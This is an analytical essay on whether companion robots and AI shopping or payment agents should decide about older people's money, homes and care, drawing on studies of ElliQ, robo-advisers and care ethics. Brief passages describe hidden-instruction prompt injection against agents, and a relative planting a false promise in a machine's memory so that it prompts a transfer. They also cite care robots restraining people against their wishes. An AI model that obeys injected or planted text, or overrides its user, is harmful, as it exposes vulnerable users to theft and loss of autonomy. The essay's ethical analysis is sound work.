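# Should Companion Machines Make Decisions About People's Lives and Money?

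## Companion machines and what it means to give one a decision

A companion machine is a robot or software agent that stays with one person over time, talks with them and learns their habits. A companion robot is a companion machine with a body. An agent, in current usage, is an AI system that takes actions to carry out tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a nurse's visit, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. The user is the person whom the machine serves and whose affairs are affected, whoever paid for it. Companion machines were first used to keep people company and remind them of things. Some can now also make purchases and payments, which raises the question of which decisions they should make about a person's money, business, home and care.

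ElliQ is a tabletop companion robot for older people. Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) describes it as looking more like a desk lamp than a person, with a metal head that turns and lights up above a touchscreen and a loudspeaker. It greets its user in the morning, asks how she slept and remembers what she tells it. Sandra Cota, a 79-year-old in the Bronx, says that if she mentions a sore back, the robot asks about it later. More than 900 older people in New York State have received one free through the state's Office for the Aging. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026), a press release from the robot's maker, reports that ElliQ is in thousands of American homes and lists reminders about medicines and appointments among its uses. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) is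 recruiting older adults to find out whether ElliQ can help them manage their health at home.

ElliQ is used in New York homes but does not handle its users' money. The director of the state office told CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely* that the office checks that a company collects no credit card details before working with it. Having a body does not yet let companion machines do much housework either. Home robots that are both helpful and lifelike remain "mostly a pipe dream", according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), though some developers are getting closer.

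Software agents do the spending. *Chatbots to always-on AI* (Shivam, 2026) describes personal agents that keep working after the user closes the app: OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark. Each Dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 applications. Muse opens websites, fills in forms and returns to the user when a task needs a decision. Dots and Muse both retain information from earlier exchanges, so they too learn their users' habits and count as companion machines under the definition above, even if nobody bought them for companionship.

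How much people buy through them is less clear. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, quotes Mastercard's head of product calling the arrival of these agents a turning point, but Mastercard sells a payment tool for them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* puts Muse at over 10 million users and reports that Uber and DoorDash have seen relatively few orders from agents. Amazon has blocked Muse from its site. The order counts are the better evidence, and they suggest that most people with such an agent do not yet let it shop. Still, a machine that combined ElliQ's daily conversation with a payment card would need only parts that are already on the market.

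### The Oxford forum and Wilks's Companion

People imagined that combination well before anyone could build it. On 26 October 2007 Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist then at the Oxford Internet Institute, brought computer and social scientists together in Oxford to discuss what they called artificial companions. Peltu and Wilks (2008) summarised the discussion in *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* and defined a companion as an agent, in software or in a body, that stays with its owner for long periods and learns the owner's preferences, habits and wishes. The meeting grew out of a European research project, COMPANIONS, which was developing a "Senior Companion" to keep lonely people company and help them access information and services.

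Several participants imagined companions that would do more than keep their owners company. Will Lowe described a machine that holds its owner to long-term plans, such as finishing a course of antibiotics, and warned that it would do this badly if its picture of the owner were rigid or outdated. Wilks speculated that a companion might act as its owner's agent on the internet and, further in the future, hold power of attorney (legal authority to act in another person's name) if the owner became incapable. Kieron O'Hara thought a companion might administer trust funds and execute a will after its owner's death.

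Participants at the forum also worried about who is liable when a companion makes a mistake while acting for someone. Wilks compared the problem to English law on animals, under which the keeper of a tiger is liable for any damage it does, while a dog's owner may escape liability unless the dog was known to be of bad character. He wondered whether machines might one day occupy a similar middle ground. Joanna Bryson had already argued in 2000 that a human should always be liable, though it would still have to be settled whether that meant the owner or the designer. Nineteen years after the forum, TNW's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* includes among its unresolved questions who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

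Wilks turned the forum's papers into an edited book in 2010. In the opening piece, *Introducing artificial Companions*, he said he meant software rather than robots and asked what legal responsibility it could carry. His contributors disagreed with him and with one another. Masthoff, whose review shares the book's title, *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions*, found no consensus on what a companion is. Some contributors wanted a confidant, but Margaret Boden objected on grounds of privacy. David Levy expected people to fall in love with their companions. Bryson wanted "servants you own", which the owner can switch off at will. Masthoff also complained that the term had become broad enough to include her robot vacuum cleaner. A definition that requires conversation and a memory of one person's habits excludes it.

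Wilks (2018) later gave the idea its clearest form in *Making Information Personal*. He described a Companion as having no overriding task, so its conversation is never complete and can continue for years, ideally for a lifetime. It belongs to one principal user, knows a great deal about that person and serves their interests. It also has access to the internet, forms some kind of relationship with its user where appropriate, and should have the manners of a Victorian lady's companion. Wilks expected it to help old people deal with utility companies demanding payment and to pay their bills from a bank account. He still called the power of attorney "wildly speculative", and he dismissed Siri and Alexa as chatbots without any real knowledge of their owners. Machines have since gained the memory and the ability to pay bills. It is harder to check whether they serve their users' interests, since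 the companies that make them have interests of their own.

### Four steps of delegation

Delegation means giving another party the power to decide or act on one's behalf. It comes in degrees, and most proposals for companion machines fall into four levels.

| Step | What the machine does | When the person consents | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Compares, warns and recommends; the person acts | Before anything happens | Nothing, until the person has acted on it |
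| Action within limits | Acts inside set bounds, such as a spending cap, a list of payees or a required approval | On setting the bounds, and again at each approval step | Cancelling or reclaiming one transaction, whose size the bounds restrict |
| Standing authority | Decides continuously and at its own discretion | Once, at the start | Withdrawing the authority, and finding and contesting what the machine has already done |
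| Substitute decision | Decides in place of a person who cannot | Beforehand, if at all | Action by somebody else |

Products on the market in late 2026 fall in the first two rows. OpenAI offers advice through ChatGPT. A user who links bank accounts sees spending, subscriptions and upcoming payments in one place, and can tell ChatGPT about a mortgage or a savings goal to inform its guidance. ChatGPT Wallet is an example of action within limits. OpenAI launched it on 13 November 2026 for a limited number of paying subscribers in the United States. As The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* explains, the user adds a card once. Before each purchase she reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with her face or a fingerprint. The payment network then issues a token, a substitute card number, so that neither the shop nor the agent sees the real one, and the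 system keeps a record of what she authorised.

That check before each purchase is an approval step, where the machine must stop and get consent. OpenAI expects to loosen it by letting users approve in advance any purchases within a spending limit, category of goods or period of time they set. Visa and OpenAI have announced similar controls, with spending caps and restrictions on merchants, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Visa expects most purchases to go back to a person for approval at first, Fortune (2026) reported. But TNW repeats a story told by Forestell, a Visa executive, in which the agent asks after a thousand approvals, "Do you want me to just not check?" A user who says yes, and leaves no cap or list of payees in place, has changed the agent's authority from limited to standing, probably without thinking of it as a decision.

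Few people want to go that far yet. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* reports a survey in which more than half of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but 6% would let one buy on its own. Forestell's story is about habit, but these answers describe attitudes before a habit has formed.

Control and reversibility fall at different rates from one step to the next. A person who grants standing authority can usually withdraw it in a minute, so on paper she has lost little control. But she is no longer asked about individual payments, so she can notice and contest a bad one only if she reads the statements. A substitute decision brings a different kind of loss, because the person who would object can no longer judge.

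### A widow and four requests

In an invented case, a widow of 82 lives alone. Her memory has begun to slip a little. She mislays letters and sometimes asks the same question twice, but she follows a conversation and knows what she owns. Her companion machine talks with her every day and has access to her accounts. It could (a) pay the electricity bill, (b) change her energy supplier, (c) lend her nephew 5,000 pounds, or (d) arrange the sale of her house to pay for care.

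It is easy to set limits on paying the electricity bill. She knows the payee, she can set a monthly sum above which the machine must ask her, and if it pays too much, the supplier can credit the difference.

Whether changing the supplier gives the machine a decision depends on how she words the request. If the machine finds a cheaper tariff and asks her about it, it is advising her and then carrying out one action she has approved. If she tells it to keep her on the best deal from now on, she has given it standing authority, because it then decides whether "best" means the lowest price this month, a price that stays fixed through the winter, or a supplier whose staff answer the telephone. If it chooses badly, she spends some months on a worse tariff and perhaps pays a fee to leave, but she can correct the mistake by switching again.

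The decision about the loan depends on whether she wants to lend, whether the nephew will repay, and what a refusal would do to the family, so caps and lists of payees help very little. The machine can tell her how much 5,000 pounds would leave in her savings, and can suggest that she and the nephew write the terms down. That is advice, and if she then orders the transfer, the machine carries out a single instruction. A machine with standing authority over her savings could make the loan without her, and getting the money back would then depend on the nephew.

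Selling the house is the hardest case, and once the sale is complete the widow has no home to go back to. While she understands the choice, she decides whether to sell, and the machine only advises her and handles the paperwork. If she no longer understands it, any sale is a substitute decision, whether a machine, a daughter or a court makes it. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, and a person can have it for one decision and lack it for another. On the same afternoon, the widow might be able to order the bill paid but unable to weigh the sale. Somebody has to judge whether she has the capacity to decide on the sale. If the machine made that judgement, and gained authority over the house whenever it found her incapable, it would be deciding the extent of its own powers.

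### Four positions and the facts that divide them

Some people would let companion machines make decisions about a user's life and money, because they think a patient and well-informed machine will often choose better than the user or the people around her. Others would let the machine inform and remind, but leave every decision about money, home or care to people. Supporters of limited authority would let the machine act within bounds that the user sets and can change, and would require approval before anything large or hard to undo. Supporters of a legal duty of loyalty would require anyone who acts for the user, through a machine or otherwise, to act for her benefit and without undisclosed conflicts of interest. The duty of loyalty concerns whose interests the machine serves more than how much it may do, so a person can combine it with any of the other positions that let the machine act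 or advise.

The disagreement is partly about values, but a good deal of it is about facts. Requiring the widow's approval protects her only if she decides freely, so it matters how strongly a machine she lives with can sway her. A spending cap still allows many small losses if outsiders can persuade the agent to pay them. Over-reliance means depending on a machine more than its reliability warrants, or so much that one cannot do without it. It would make the right to take a decision back of little use, because after three years in which the machine has paid every bill, the widow may not remember how to pay them herself. For decisions about the house, the machine should be compared with the relatives and officials who would otherwise decide for her, since they also make mistakes and sometimes steal.

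The first two of these concern influence, which runs both ways between people and machines. Even a very simple machine can sway people. Peltu and Wilks retell the case of an elderly Japanese woman who kissed her talking doll and felt safer when it was chattering in the next room. She admitted that praying at her dead husband's shrine had not helped. Origo reports that ElliQ users in the New York programme interact with the robot 41 times a day on average, which gives it many chances to make suggestions. The forum had already imagined a supermarket giving lonely customers simple companions that would chat with them about shopping.

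People sway machines too. Users plead or insist, and a visitor can talk to the machine in the kitchen. A stranger can sway one remotely with a hidden instruction, which is text placed in a web page or message to make an agent that reads it obey the writer. By October 2026, agents had already been "rummaging around bank accounts", as Roberts put it.

The two kinds of influence can also combine. Suppose the nephew tells the machine, while his aunt is out of the room, that she has promised him the 5,000 pounds. The machine stores this with everything else about her life, and the next morning it kindly reminds her of her promise. She does not remember making one, but she forgets things now and the machine is usually right, so she approves the transfer with her fingerprint.

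## The case for entrusting decisions to machines

The nephew who invents a promise of 5,000 pounds could cheat his aunt with the same lie without a machine. People who would entrust more decisions to companion machines compare them with the arrangements older people have now, such as a care home they did not choose, a son who holds his mother's bank card, or savings that nobody has looked at for years. Hardly anyone defends the whole position. The arguments for it come from ethicists, economists and lawyers, several of whom would stop well short of giving a machine control of a bank account.

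### Staying at home for longer

Allen Coin and Veljko Dubljević of North Carolina State University argue that carebots can help people stay independent, according to Medical Xpress' *Tackling ethics concerns regarding use of 'carebots' to assist older adults* (2020). They use "carebot" for anything from an app that reminds people to take their medicine to a robot that helps a patient out of bed. They have in mind people who want to live at home but cannot afford a carer there. Moving someone with dementia away from familiar surroundings can speed up their decline, so a carebot that lets them stay for months or years longer may help them keep a better quality of life and more of their autonomy. Coin adds that people should be able to choose how they are cared for, so someone who prefers a carebot to a care home should be able to have one.

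The argument depends heavily on whether a machine can postpone a move out of the home. A reminder app and a robot that can lift someone out of bed have very different chances of doing so, and home robots still do little physical work. Money is relevant because living at home involves paperwork. A woman who cooks and dresses without help but loses the letters from her electricity supplier needs somebody to deal with the bills, and a machine could do it. Coin and Dubljević do not propose this themselves, though it fits their premises. They also agree with their critics that carebots should not replace human workers.

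The argument assumes that the older person chooses the machine. In practice, a daughter may order it, or a local authority may supply it because it costs less than a visiting carer. *How concerned should we be about carebots* (2025), a comment from the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, warns that a carebot placed in someone's home could be constantly broken, out of date or no help with what the person needs. It expresses the hope that carebots will be one of many kinds of human and technical support. If the widow's only alternative is a care home she dreads, accepting the machine is still a choice, but it is weak evidence of how much authority she would give it if she could also have a human helper.

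*Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, by Sorell and Draper (2014), gives autonomy priority among the purposes of a home companion robot for frail older people who still have decision-making capacity. That priority supports using the robot but also limits it. A person whose independence comes first is free to ignore its reminders, or to keep a worse energy tariff because she likes the supplier. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* objects that makers who give a robot human features to win trust and compliance may violate the autonomy that the robot was meant to protect.

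### Relatives, strangers and too few carers

Coin grants that bad things can happen to a person in a robot's care, but replies that they also happen in human care, where elder abuse is "a huge problem". Figures on financial exploitation support him. An estimated one in ten older Americans suffers it, according to AARP, the American association for older people. AARP (2023), working with the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, estimated that people over 60 lose $28.3 billion a year this way, 72% of it ($20.3 billion) to people they know. Of the victims who know the perpetrator, 87.5% never report it to the authorities, compared with a third of those cheated by strangers.

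Such totals are rough, and AARP notes that earlier estimates were $2.9 billion, $36.5 billion and $273.5 billion. The share taken by relatives and other trusted people also depends on what is counted. FinCEN, the financial crimes bureau of the US Treasury, analysed reports of suspected exploitation, most of them from banks. About 80% involved scams by strangers or impostors, and about 20% involved theft by a trusted person, most often an adult child. The two results are compatible because FinCEN counted reports, while AARP estimated dollars, including unreported losses. Theft by a relative can go unreported because, for example, a daughter with access to her mother's account makes transfers that look ordinary to the bank.

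Losses to strangers have been growing too. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, about 60% more than the year before, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*. Investment, cryptocurrency, technical support and romance scams caused the largest losses. AARP's estimate that relatives and acquaintances account for 72% of losses predates this rise, so their share may have fallen since.

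Older people may also manage their own money less well. Finke, Howe and Huston wrote in 2017 about the decline of financial literacy in old age, and Mazzonna and Peracchi asked in 2024 whether older people notice their own cognitive decline. People who don't notice it have no reason to ask for help, which strengthens the case for a machine that is already there. But the decline does not begin at the same age for everyone. In the French savings plans described below, investors aged 54 earned slightly more than investors aged 36 before any machine advised them.

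Coin expects the number of older adults who need care to outgrow the number of people trained to give it, and Dubljević mentions nurses who burn out from overwork. Neither gives a figure for the shortage. A shortage of carers is a strong reason to want machines that lift, fetch and remind, but a weaker reason to give them authority over money, since a carer who washes and feeds someone usually shouldn't make decisions about that person's savings.

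The best reply to this argument is that a relative could still control the money, since an adult child may well set up the machine, choose its limits and keep the password. Most of the scam reports that FinCEN analysed referred to account takeover by somebody unknown to the victim, and a machine with access to a person's accounts gives a thief one more thing to take over. So few companion machines handle money that there is no rate of loss to compare with the human figures. The figures do support using a machine to monitor an account. With permission to view the widow's account but not to spend from it, a machine could notice that 400 pounds a week has started going to a new payee and tell her, or a second person she named earlier.

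### What automated advice did for investors

The best field evidence that machines can manage savings comes from robo-advisers, programs that propose or run a portfolio based on an investor's goals and tolerance for risk. In *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, Rossi and Utkus (2024) studied more than 55,000 clients of the American fund company Vanguard who signed up for its automated service between 2015 and 2017. All had previously managed their own investments, and they were well off, with a median portfolio of $407,652. A human adviser explained the plan to each client. Once the client accepted it, the program traded for her and checked her holdings every quarter.

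The portfolios changed a great deal. The share in index funds, which track a whole market at low cost, rose from 46% to 81%, and the share in international funds from 11% to 31%. Cash fell from 19% to 2%. Expected returns dropped slightly, but risk dropped much more. Rossi and Utkus measured the result with the Sharpe ratio, the return above that of a safe asset divided by the volatility of the portfolio:

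Sharpe ratio = (return − safe return) / volatility

The ratio of returns to volatility rose by 16.1%, because volatility fell by 15.8% while returns fell only slightly. Clients also spent about six fewer hours a year on their investments, a saving that Rossi and Utkus value at $450. The investors who gained most had held few shares, few index funds and few foreign investments, and they were also the most likely to join and to stay.

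The benefit is less clear for costs. Average fund charges fell from 0.23% to 0.10% of assets a year, but Vanguard also charged up to 0.30% for the advice, so a client with average fund charges who paid the full advice fee paid more in total than before. Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive rather than causal because clients chose whether to join. Utkus worked in research at Vanguard until 2020.

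In an earlier study, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) found a similar pattern of gains among users of a tool that recommended changes to their portfolios of individual shares but left them to place each trade. Investors with poorly diversified holdings ended up with less volatility and better returns, while those already well diversified gained less.

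Bhattacharya and colleagues reported in 2012 that they had offered German households unbiased advice and that very few had followed it. Rossi and Utkus infer that advice, from people or machines, works only when it is carried out automatically. If they are right, a machine that only advises will change little for most people, and the case for letting it act becomes much stronger.

Bianchi and Brière (2026), in *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?*, offer evidence on the other side. They studied employee savings plans run by the French asset manager Amundi, where Brière works, using records from January 2016 to June 2021. The median account held 12,918 euros. The robot proposed an allocation, which the employee could accept, ignore or change right afterwards. If her holdings later drifted too far from the target, the robot emailed her, but it had no authority to rebalance them without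 her.

Investors with lower returns and less money gained more. Those who had been earning 0.2% a year gained 5.95 percentage points, while those who had been earning 8.7% gained 1.17. Investors with 845 euros gained 3.45 points, compared with 2.03 for those with 16,800 euros. These returns are after fees but not adjusted for risk, and part of the gain is the ordinary reward for holding more shares.

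Another part of the gain came from regular monitoring. The robot checks portfolios every month, a dull job that people tend to neglect, and writes to investors when something is off. To separate this effect from that of the initial portfolio change, Bianchi and Brière looked at 1,295 people who had filled in the robot's questionnaire but declined the service, and whose share of equities was already within five percentage points of what it proposed. The robot would have changed little for them on the first day, so their results show roughly what happens when investors look after a similar portfolio alone. Measured against this group, 76% of the gain for investors with the lowest returns came from how they adjusted their portfolios after joining.

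The French investors made every decision themselves and still did better, which counts against the view that a machine must act by itself to be useful. But by November 2018 only 14,635 of the 646,884 employees with access to Amundi's robot had subscribed, a little over 2%. Advice that people have to seek out and accept reaches few of them, though a service that trades automatically also needs people to sign up first.

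The results were uneven, though nobody intended this. The robot did not take sex into account, and women had earned as much as men before it arrived. Afterwards men earned 0.43 points more, partly because fewer women joined and partly because women reported less tolerance for risk, so the robot proposed fewer shares to them. Investors aged 54 gained 2.08 points, compared with 3.31 for those aged 36. Hardly anyone in the sample was over 65, so it would be rash to infer the widow's prospects from these results.

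These programs also differ in kind from a companion machine. The French robot calculated its proposals from an investment horizon and a risk score. Bianchi and Brière count such verifiable procedures among the advantages of robo-advisers because they may limit biased advice. A relative also cannot persuade a formula to lend him money. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary conversation loses some of that protection, and agents have already made expensive mistakes with real money.

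### Agents that compare and switch

People also lose money through inattention outside investing. "The End of Shopping", a forthcoming *William & Mary Law Review* article by law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, describes what an agent might do about this. Its abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Bartholomew & Becher paper on AI shopping agents*, describes systems becoming able to open accounts, cancel subscriptions and complete purchases without human oversight. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (2026), Bartholomew and Becher imagine a person waking up to find that an agent has changed her car insurer overnight. They write that an agent can track prices and read the terms of service, and that it avoids many of the biases that mislead human shoppers.

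The National Law Review applies the idea to banking and insurance, where it may be most persuasive. Financial products have long terms and individual prices, and people often stay with a bank or an insurer only because leaving is a nuisance. An agent could move savings when a fixed-term deposit matures, refinance a loan when rates fall, or find a new insurer after the premium goes up. It could also handle tedious tasks such as redirecting a salary to the new account and closing the old one. This help would appeal to a widow who has paid too much for electricity since her husband died.

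This argument is the closest to a case for standing authority, because much of the value comes from acting when the customer is not thinking about her insurance. An agent that has to ask her each time may still be waiting for an answer when the offer lapses. But the claims are about what agents could do, and nobody has yet followed thousands of customers before and after they started using an agent, as Rossi and Utkus did with investors.

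Bartholomew and Becher do not advocate full delegation either. They fear that a dominant retailer's agent will favour the retailer's own products, and that customers will find this harder to detect than bias in a salesman. They also think shopping is valuable in itself, because people express their convictions through what they buy, choose gifts to show care, and learn to compare and save. In *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, Bartholomew (2026) points out that Americans spend more time shopping than on education or volunteering. An agent trained on past purchases might also keep buying what once suited its owner, even after the owner has changed. Bartholomew and Becher propose audited disclosure of how agents rank products, the right to move one's data to a competitor, and a real off button.

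The objection that shopping has meaning seems stronger for gifts than for electricity. Few people would miss comparing tariffs, and an 82-year-old may reasonably decide to stop doing it. The objection that agents may be biased is stronger in finance. In an example from the National Law Review, an agent told to find the best mortgage applies to a more expensive lender because that lender pays the platform a referral fee. The customer would save an evening of reading but could make higher payments for twenty-five years.

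### What company is worth

The remaining argument is that companion machines do people good just by being there, and that a machine that knows someone well can act for her better. The usual example is ElliQ, the tabletop robot in the New York programme. In 2023 the state's Office for the Aging and the robot's maker, Intuition Robotics, announced the results of a pilot with more than 800 people. ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) repeats their headline figure and refers to unpublished data. The Robot Report adds that some users interacted with ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six days a week.

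A post on the ElliQ company blog from the same period suggests that the 95% figure is the proportion of users who reported feeling less lonely, not the amount by which their loneliness fell. The company sent a questionnaire to 278 randomly chosen people who had used the robot for at least 30 days, and 173 completed it. Of these, 95.9% said that ElliQ had reduced their loneliness. If none of the 105 who did not answer had benefited, the proportion would be about 60%. The survey excluded people who gave up on the robot in the first month.

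The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the robot's effect from that of a new gadget or of attention from the people who installed it. Elizabeth Broadbent, a professor of health psychology who described the robot's development in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (2024), told The Robot Report that a large majority of respondents had found the robot a good companion. She defended the value of observational studies and said the next step would be a randomised trial, "half with ElliQ and half with something else".

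Researchers have begun to run such trials. MedPath lists a randomised study of ElliQ among older adults living alone, sponsored by Baycrest, as completed. The study set out to measure loneliness, quality of life, mood and caregivers' experience. Its design is better than that of the company's survey, but the registry entry describes what researchers planned to measure, which is not evidence of benefit. Murayama and Takase's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* reports a randomised trial of other robots among older people living in the community in Japan, and notes that most earlier studies took place in care facilities in Western countries.

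Many users quite plausibly feel better with ElliQ in the room, which is good for a lonely person even if the size of the benefit is unknown. A lonely person who feels better might also be less receptive to a stranger who courts her online for money, though nobody in these studies measured that. ElliQ keeps New Yorkers company without handling their money, so people can get this benefit without delegating decisions to a machine.

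### How much authority the arguments support

If every premise is true, the machine helps the widow stay at home longer, is more reliable than the people around her, handles money competently and is company she enjoys. She would then have good reason to let it pay the electricity bill, watch her accounts and look for a cheaper supplier. Forbidding all of this to protect her would cost her money and might make her less independent.

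Standing authority is justified only if consulting her would be a greater burden than the mistakes she would catch. None of the evidence establishes this. Vanguard's clients gave the program limited authority, with fairly wide bounds, to trade within a written plan they had accepted. Amundi's customers approved each new allocation. The argument from inertia comes closest, and it may be enough for choosing an energy supplier, because tariffs change often and a poor choice costs little to reverse. Even there, she could set the terms in advance, such as no exit fee above 50 pounds and no contract longer than a year.

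An agent can compare thousands of mortgages, but it can't look up whether she wants to lend her nephew money and could bear to lose it. And if she still wants to live in her house, the argument from independence counts against letting the machine sell it.

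## The case for keeping decisions with people

Opponents of delegation can accept that a machine would find the widow a better energy tariff, but they worry more about what happens to her and the people around her once a machine makes decisions that people used to make. Most of their objections come from writing on care robots, courts and companies, so they need some adapting before they apply to decisions about a bank account. Vandemeulebroucke, Dierckx de Casterle and Gastmans (2017) complained that earlier studies of care robots for older people had left out some ethical arguments and analysed the others only to a limited extent. Writing out the premises helps because the objections rule out quite different things.

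### Judgement

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed when people confided in it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should keep some decisions away from computers even if computers can make them. *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes the central passage, in which he accepts that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions but says they "ought not be given such tasks".

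Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, so a programmer can automate it. Choosing takes judgement, which also draws on emotions and other things that nobody can calculate. Weizenbaum argued that some decisions call for compassion and wisdom, which a computer lacks, and that a correct answer does not make up for this lack, because the computer reaches it on grounds that no person should accept. He concluded that people should make such decisions themselves, however accurate computers become.

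This is different from saying that the risks of computers outweigh their benefits. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, had already described the typical essay on the subject, which lists the good things computers have done and then cautions about problems. He also worried about how computers change people's view of themselves. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his claim that computers had amplified an older pressure towards a "mechanistic image" of man. The widow's loan shows what this could mean in a household. A machine that handles the nephew's request will probably look at his income and his record of repaying debts, because it can measure them. It is less likely to consider that he drove her to the hospital every week while her husband was dying.

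One reply is that people affected by a decision may care more about the result than about how it was reached. A law article, *Can Should Computers Replace Judges*, assumes an algorithm that settles even the hardest cases under existing law, leaving no room for a judge's discretion. It then asks what people would lose or gain if computers decided every case. They would at least gain consistency, and a defendant who expects a prejudiced judge might gladly give up the chance of compassion. Relatives are not always compassionate either. For example, a daughter who decides whether to sell her mother's house may stand to inherit the proceeds.

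Weizenbaum's argument is also much weaker for the widow, who is deciding about her own savings, than for substitute decisions, where somebody decides about another person's life, as a judge or psychiatrist does. She is free to toss a coin over whether to lend 5,000 pounds, so it is hard to see whom she wrongs by letting a machine choose. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) welcomed the book as a challenge to sharpen our moral criteria. Those criteria would have to be much more precise to be useful in a household, since "calls for wisdom" doesn't settle whether a machine may choose an electricity supplier.

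### Deception

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, object to robot companionship itself. Robert Sparrow is a philosopher and Linda Sparrow a consultant on aged care. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Robots do not feel affection or concern for anyone.
2. People who feel that a robot cares for them usually believe, consciously or not, that it does have such feelings.
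3. People want to be loved and cared for, and a false belief that they are does not give them what they want.
4. Anyone who gives them a robot in order to produce that belief deceives them, even with kind intentions.

Sparrow and Sparrow conclude that it is unethical to use robots to provide emotional care and companionship. To support their third premise, they borrow Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give people convincing experiences of a much better life. Most people would refuse to exchange their real lives for it, which suggests that they want more than pleasant experiences. Sparrow and Sparrow also think that we have a duty to see the world as it is, though they call failing to do so a minor fault.

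They accept that some people may enjoy a robot without any illusions about it, and compare this to having an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for company. They also accept that if robots ever became capable of real friendship, there would be nothing wrong with befriending them. They consider this highly unlikely, because they think somebody who shares none of our frailties cannot respond properly to our suffering.

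The second premise is the easiest to attack. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) suggest in *Granny and the robots* that older people may treat a robot as if it were alive while knowing that it isn't, much as a theatre audience suspends disbelief. A widow who says goodnight to a robot that looks like a desk lamp may be pretending, in which case nobody has deceived her. But if the robot tells her that it missed her while she was in hospital, and she believes it, its makers have misled her.

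Sharkey and Sharkey cite work by Turkle and colleagues in which children met two robots at MIT. The researchers showed the children how the robots worked, but the children still saw them as "sort of alive" and capable of friendship. Understanding how a robot works therefore does not always remove the impression that it is alive. Dementia makes this worse, because someone who began by pretending that a robot was alive may forget that she was pretending.

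Sparrow and Sparrow wanted older people themselves to settle the matter through a deliberative poll, in which a representative group would question both roboticists and their critics at length before voting. The organisers would also have to offer real alternatives, such as more expensive human care or shorter visits from a person, since almost anybody would prefer a robot to no care at all. Sparrow and Sparrow predicted that voters in such a poll would reject most of the proposed uses of robots in aged care.

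The nearest thing so far is a survey by Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*. In June 2020 they questioned an online research panel in Oregon and analysed the answers of 825 adults with an average age of 64. They described companion robots briefly and showed pictures of two, one of them ElliQ. Some 69% thought that a talking companion would probably or definitely not make them feel less lonely. Berridge and colleagues also asked people to imagine that they had dementia and that their main carer let them believe an artificial companion was a real human. Again 69% were uncomfortable with the idea, while 31% were comfortable with it. Older people were the more sceptical group on both questions:

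| | 65 and over | Under 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted that it would make them less lonely | 76% | 58% |
| Uncomfortable with being allowed to believe it was human | 73% | 64% |

These answers support the objection to misleading people, but nobody asked the panel about pretending. The respondents also had less information than members of a deliberative poll would have. Nearly all were white, 42% had at least a master's degree, and 84% were very confident with computers. People who reported memory problems were somewhat more likely to expect a benefit, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after Berridge and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other factors.

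People who already need care may object less to care robots. Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues (2022), in *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*, asked Americans online to imagine living in a nursing home where either a person or a robot brought them a drink or helped them wash. Those who didn't need care expected to feel much less comfortable with the robot, especially when it brought the drink. Those who said they needed care expected to feel about the same with either. In a pilot by Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, eleven older adults and nine family members talked with a humanoid robot. Nearly all considered such robots valuable company against loneliness, though many worried about patronising language. These studies weaken the claim that older people don't want robots, but they don't show that anyone wants a robot to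 mislead them.

Some people would allow a little deception. In *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit*, Dreiman imagines an 85-year-old man with dementia who asks when his dead mother is coming to visit. Dreiman would let the robot deceive him if it can't change the subject, because the truth would distress him and matters little to his care. But the robot may not deceive a 95-year-old woman about an operation, even if she has lost much of her cognitive capacity and might refuse it if told the truth. By the same rule, a machine should never deceive the widow about her house.

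When a companion machine makes decisions about its owner's money, the main issue is why the owner gave it authority. If she lets it look after her savings because she thinks it is fond of her, her consent rests on a mistake, which someone who profits from the arrangement may have encouraged. The objection doesn't apply to a bill-paying program with no voice or name, or to a talkative robot whose owner knows what it is and gives it a payment card because it pays bills well.

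### Liberty and human contact

Sharkey and Sharkey list six concerns about robot care: less human contact, a feeling of being treated as an object, loss of privacy, loss of liberty, deception and infantilisation, and how much control an older person should have over a robot. In their best-known example, which concerns liberty, a robot that can recognise danger might turn off a cooker that someone has left on. It might also gently restrain a woman about to climb on a chair to reach a cupboard, or take fattening food away from her. They fear a slippery slope to "authoritarian robotics".

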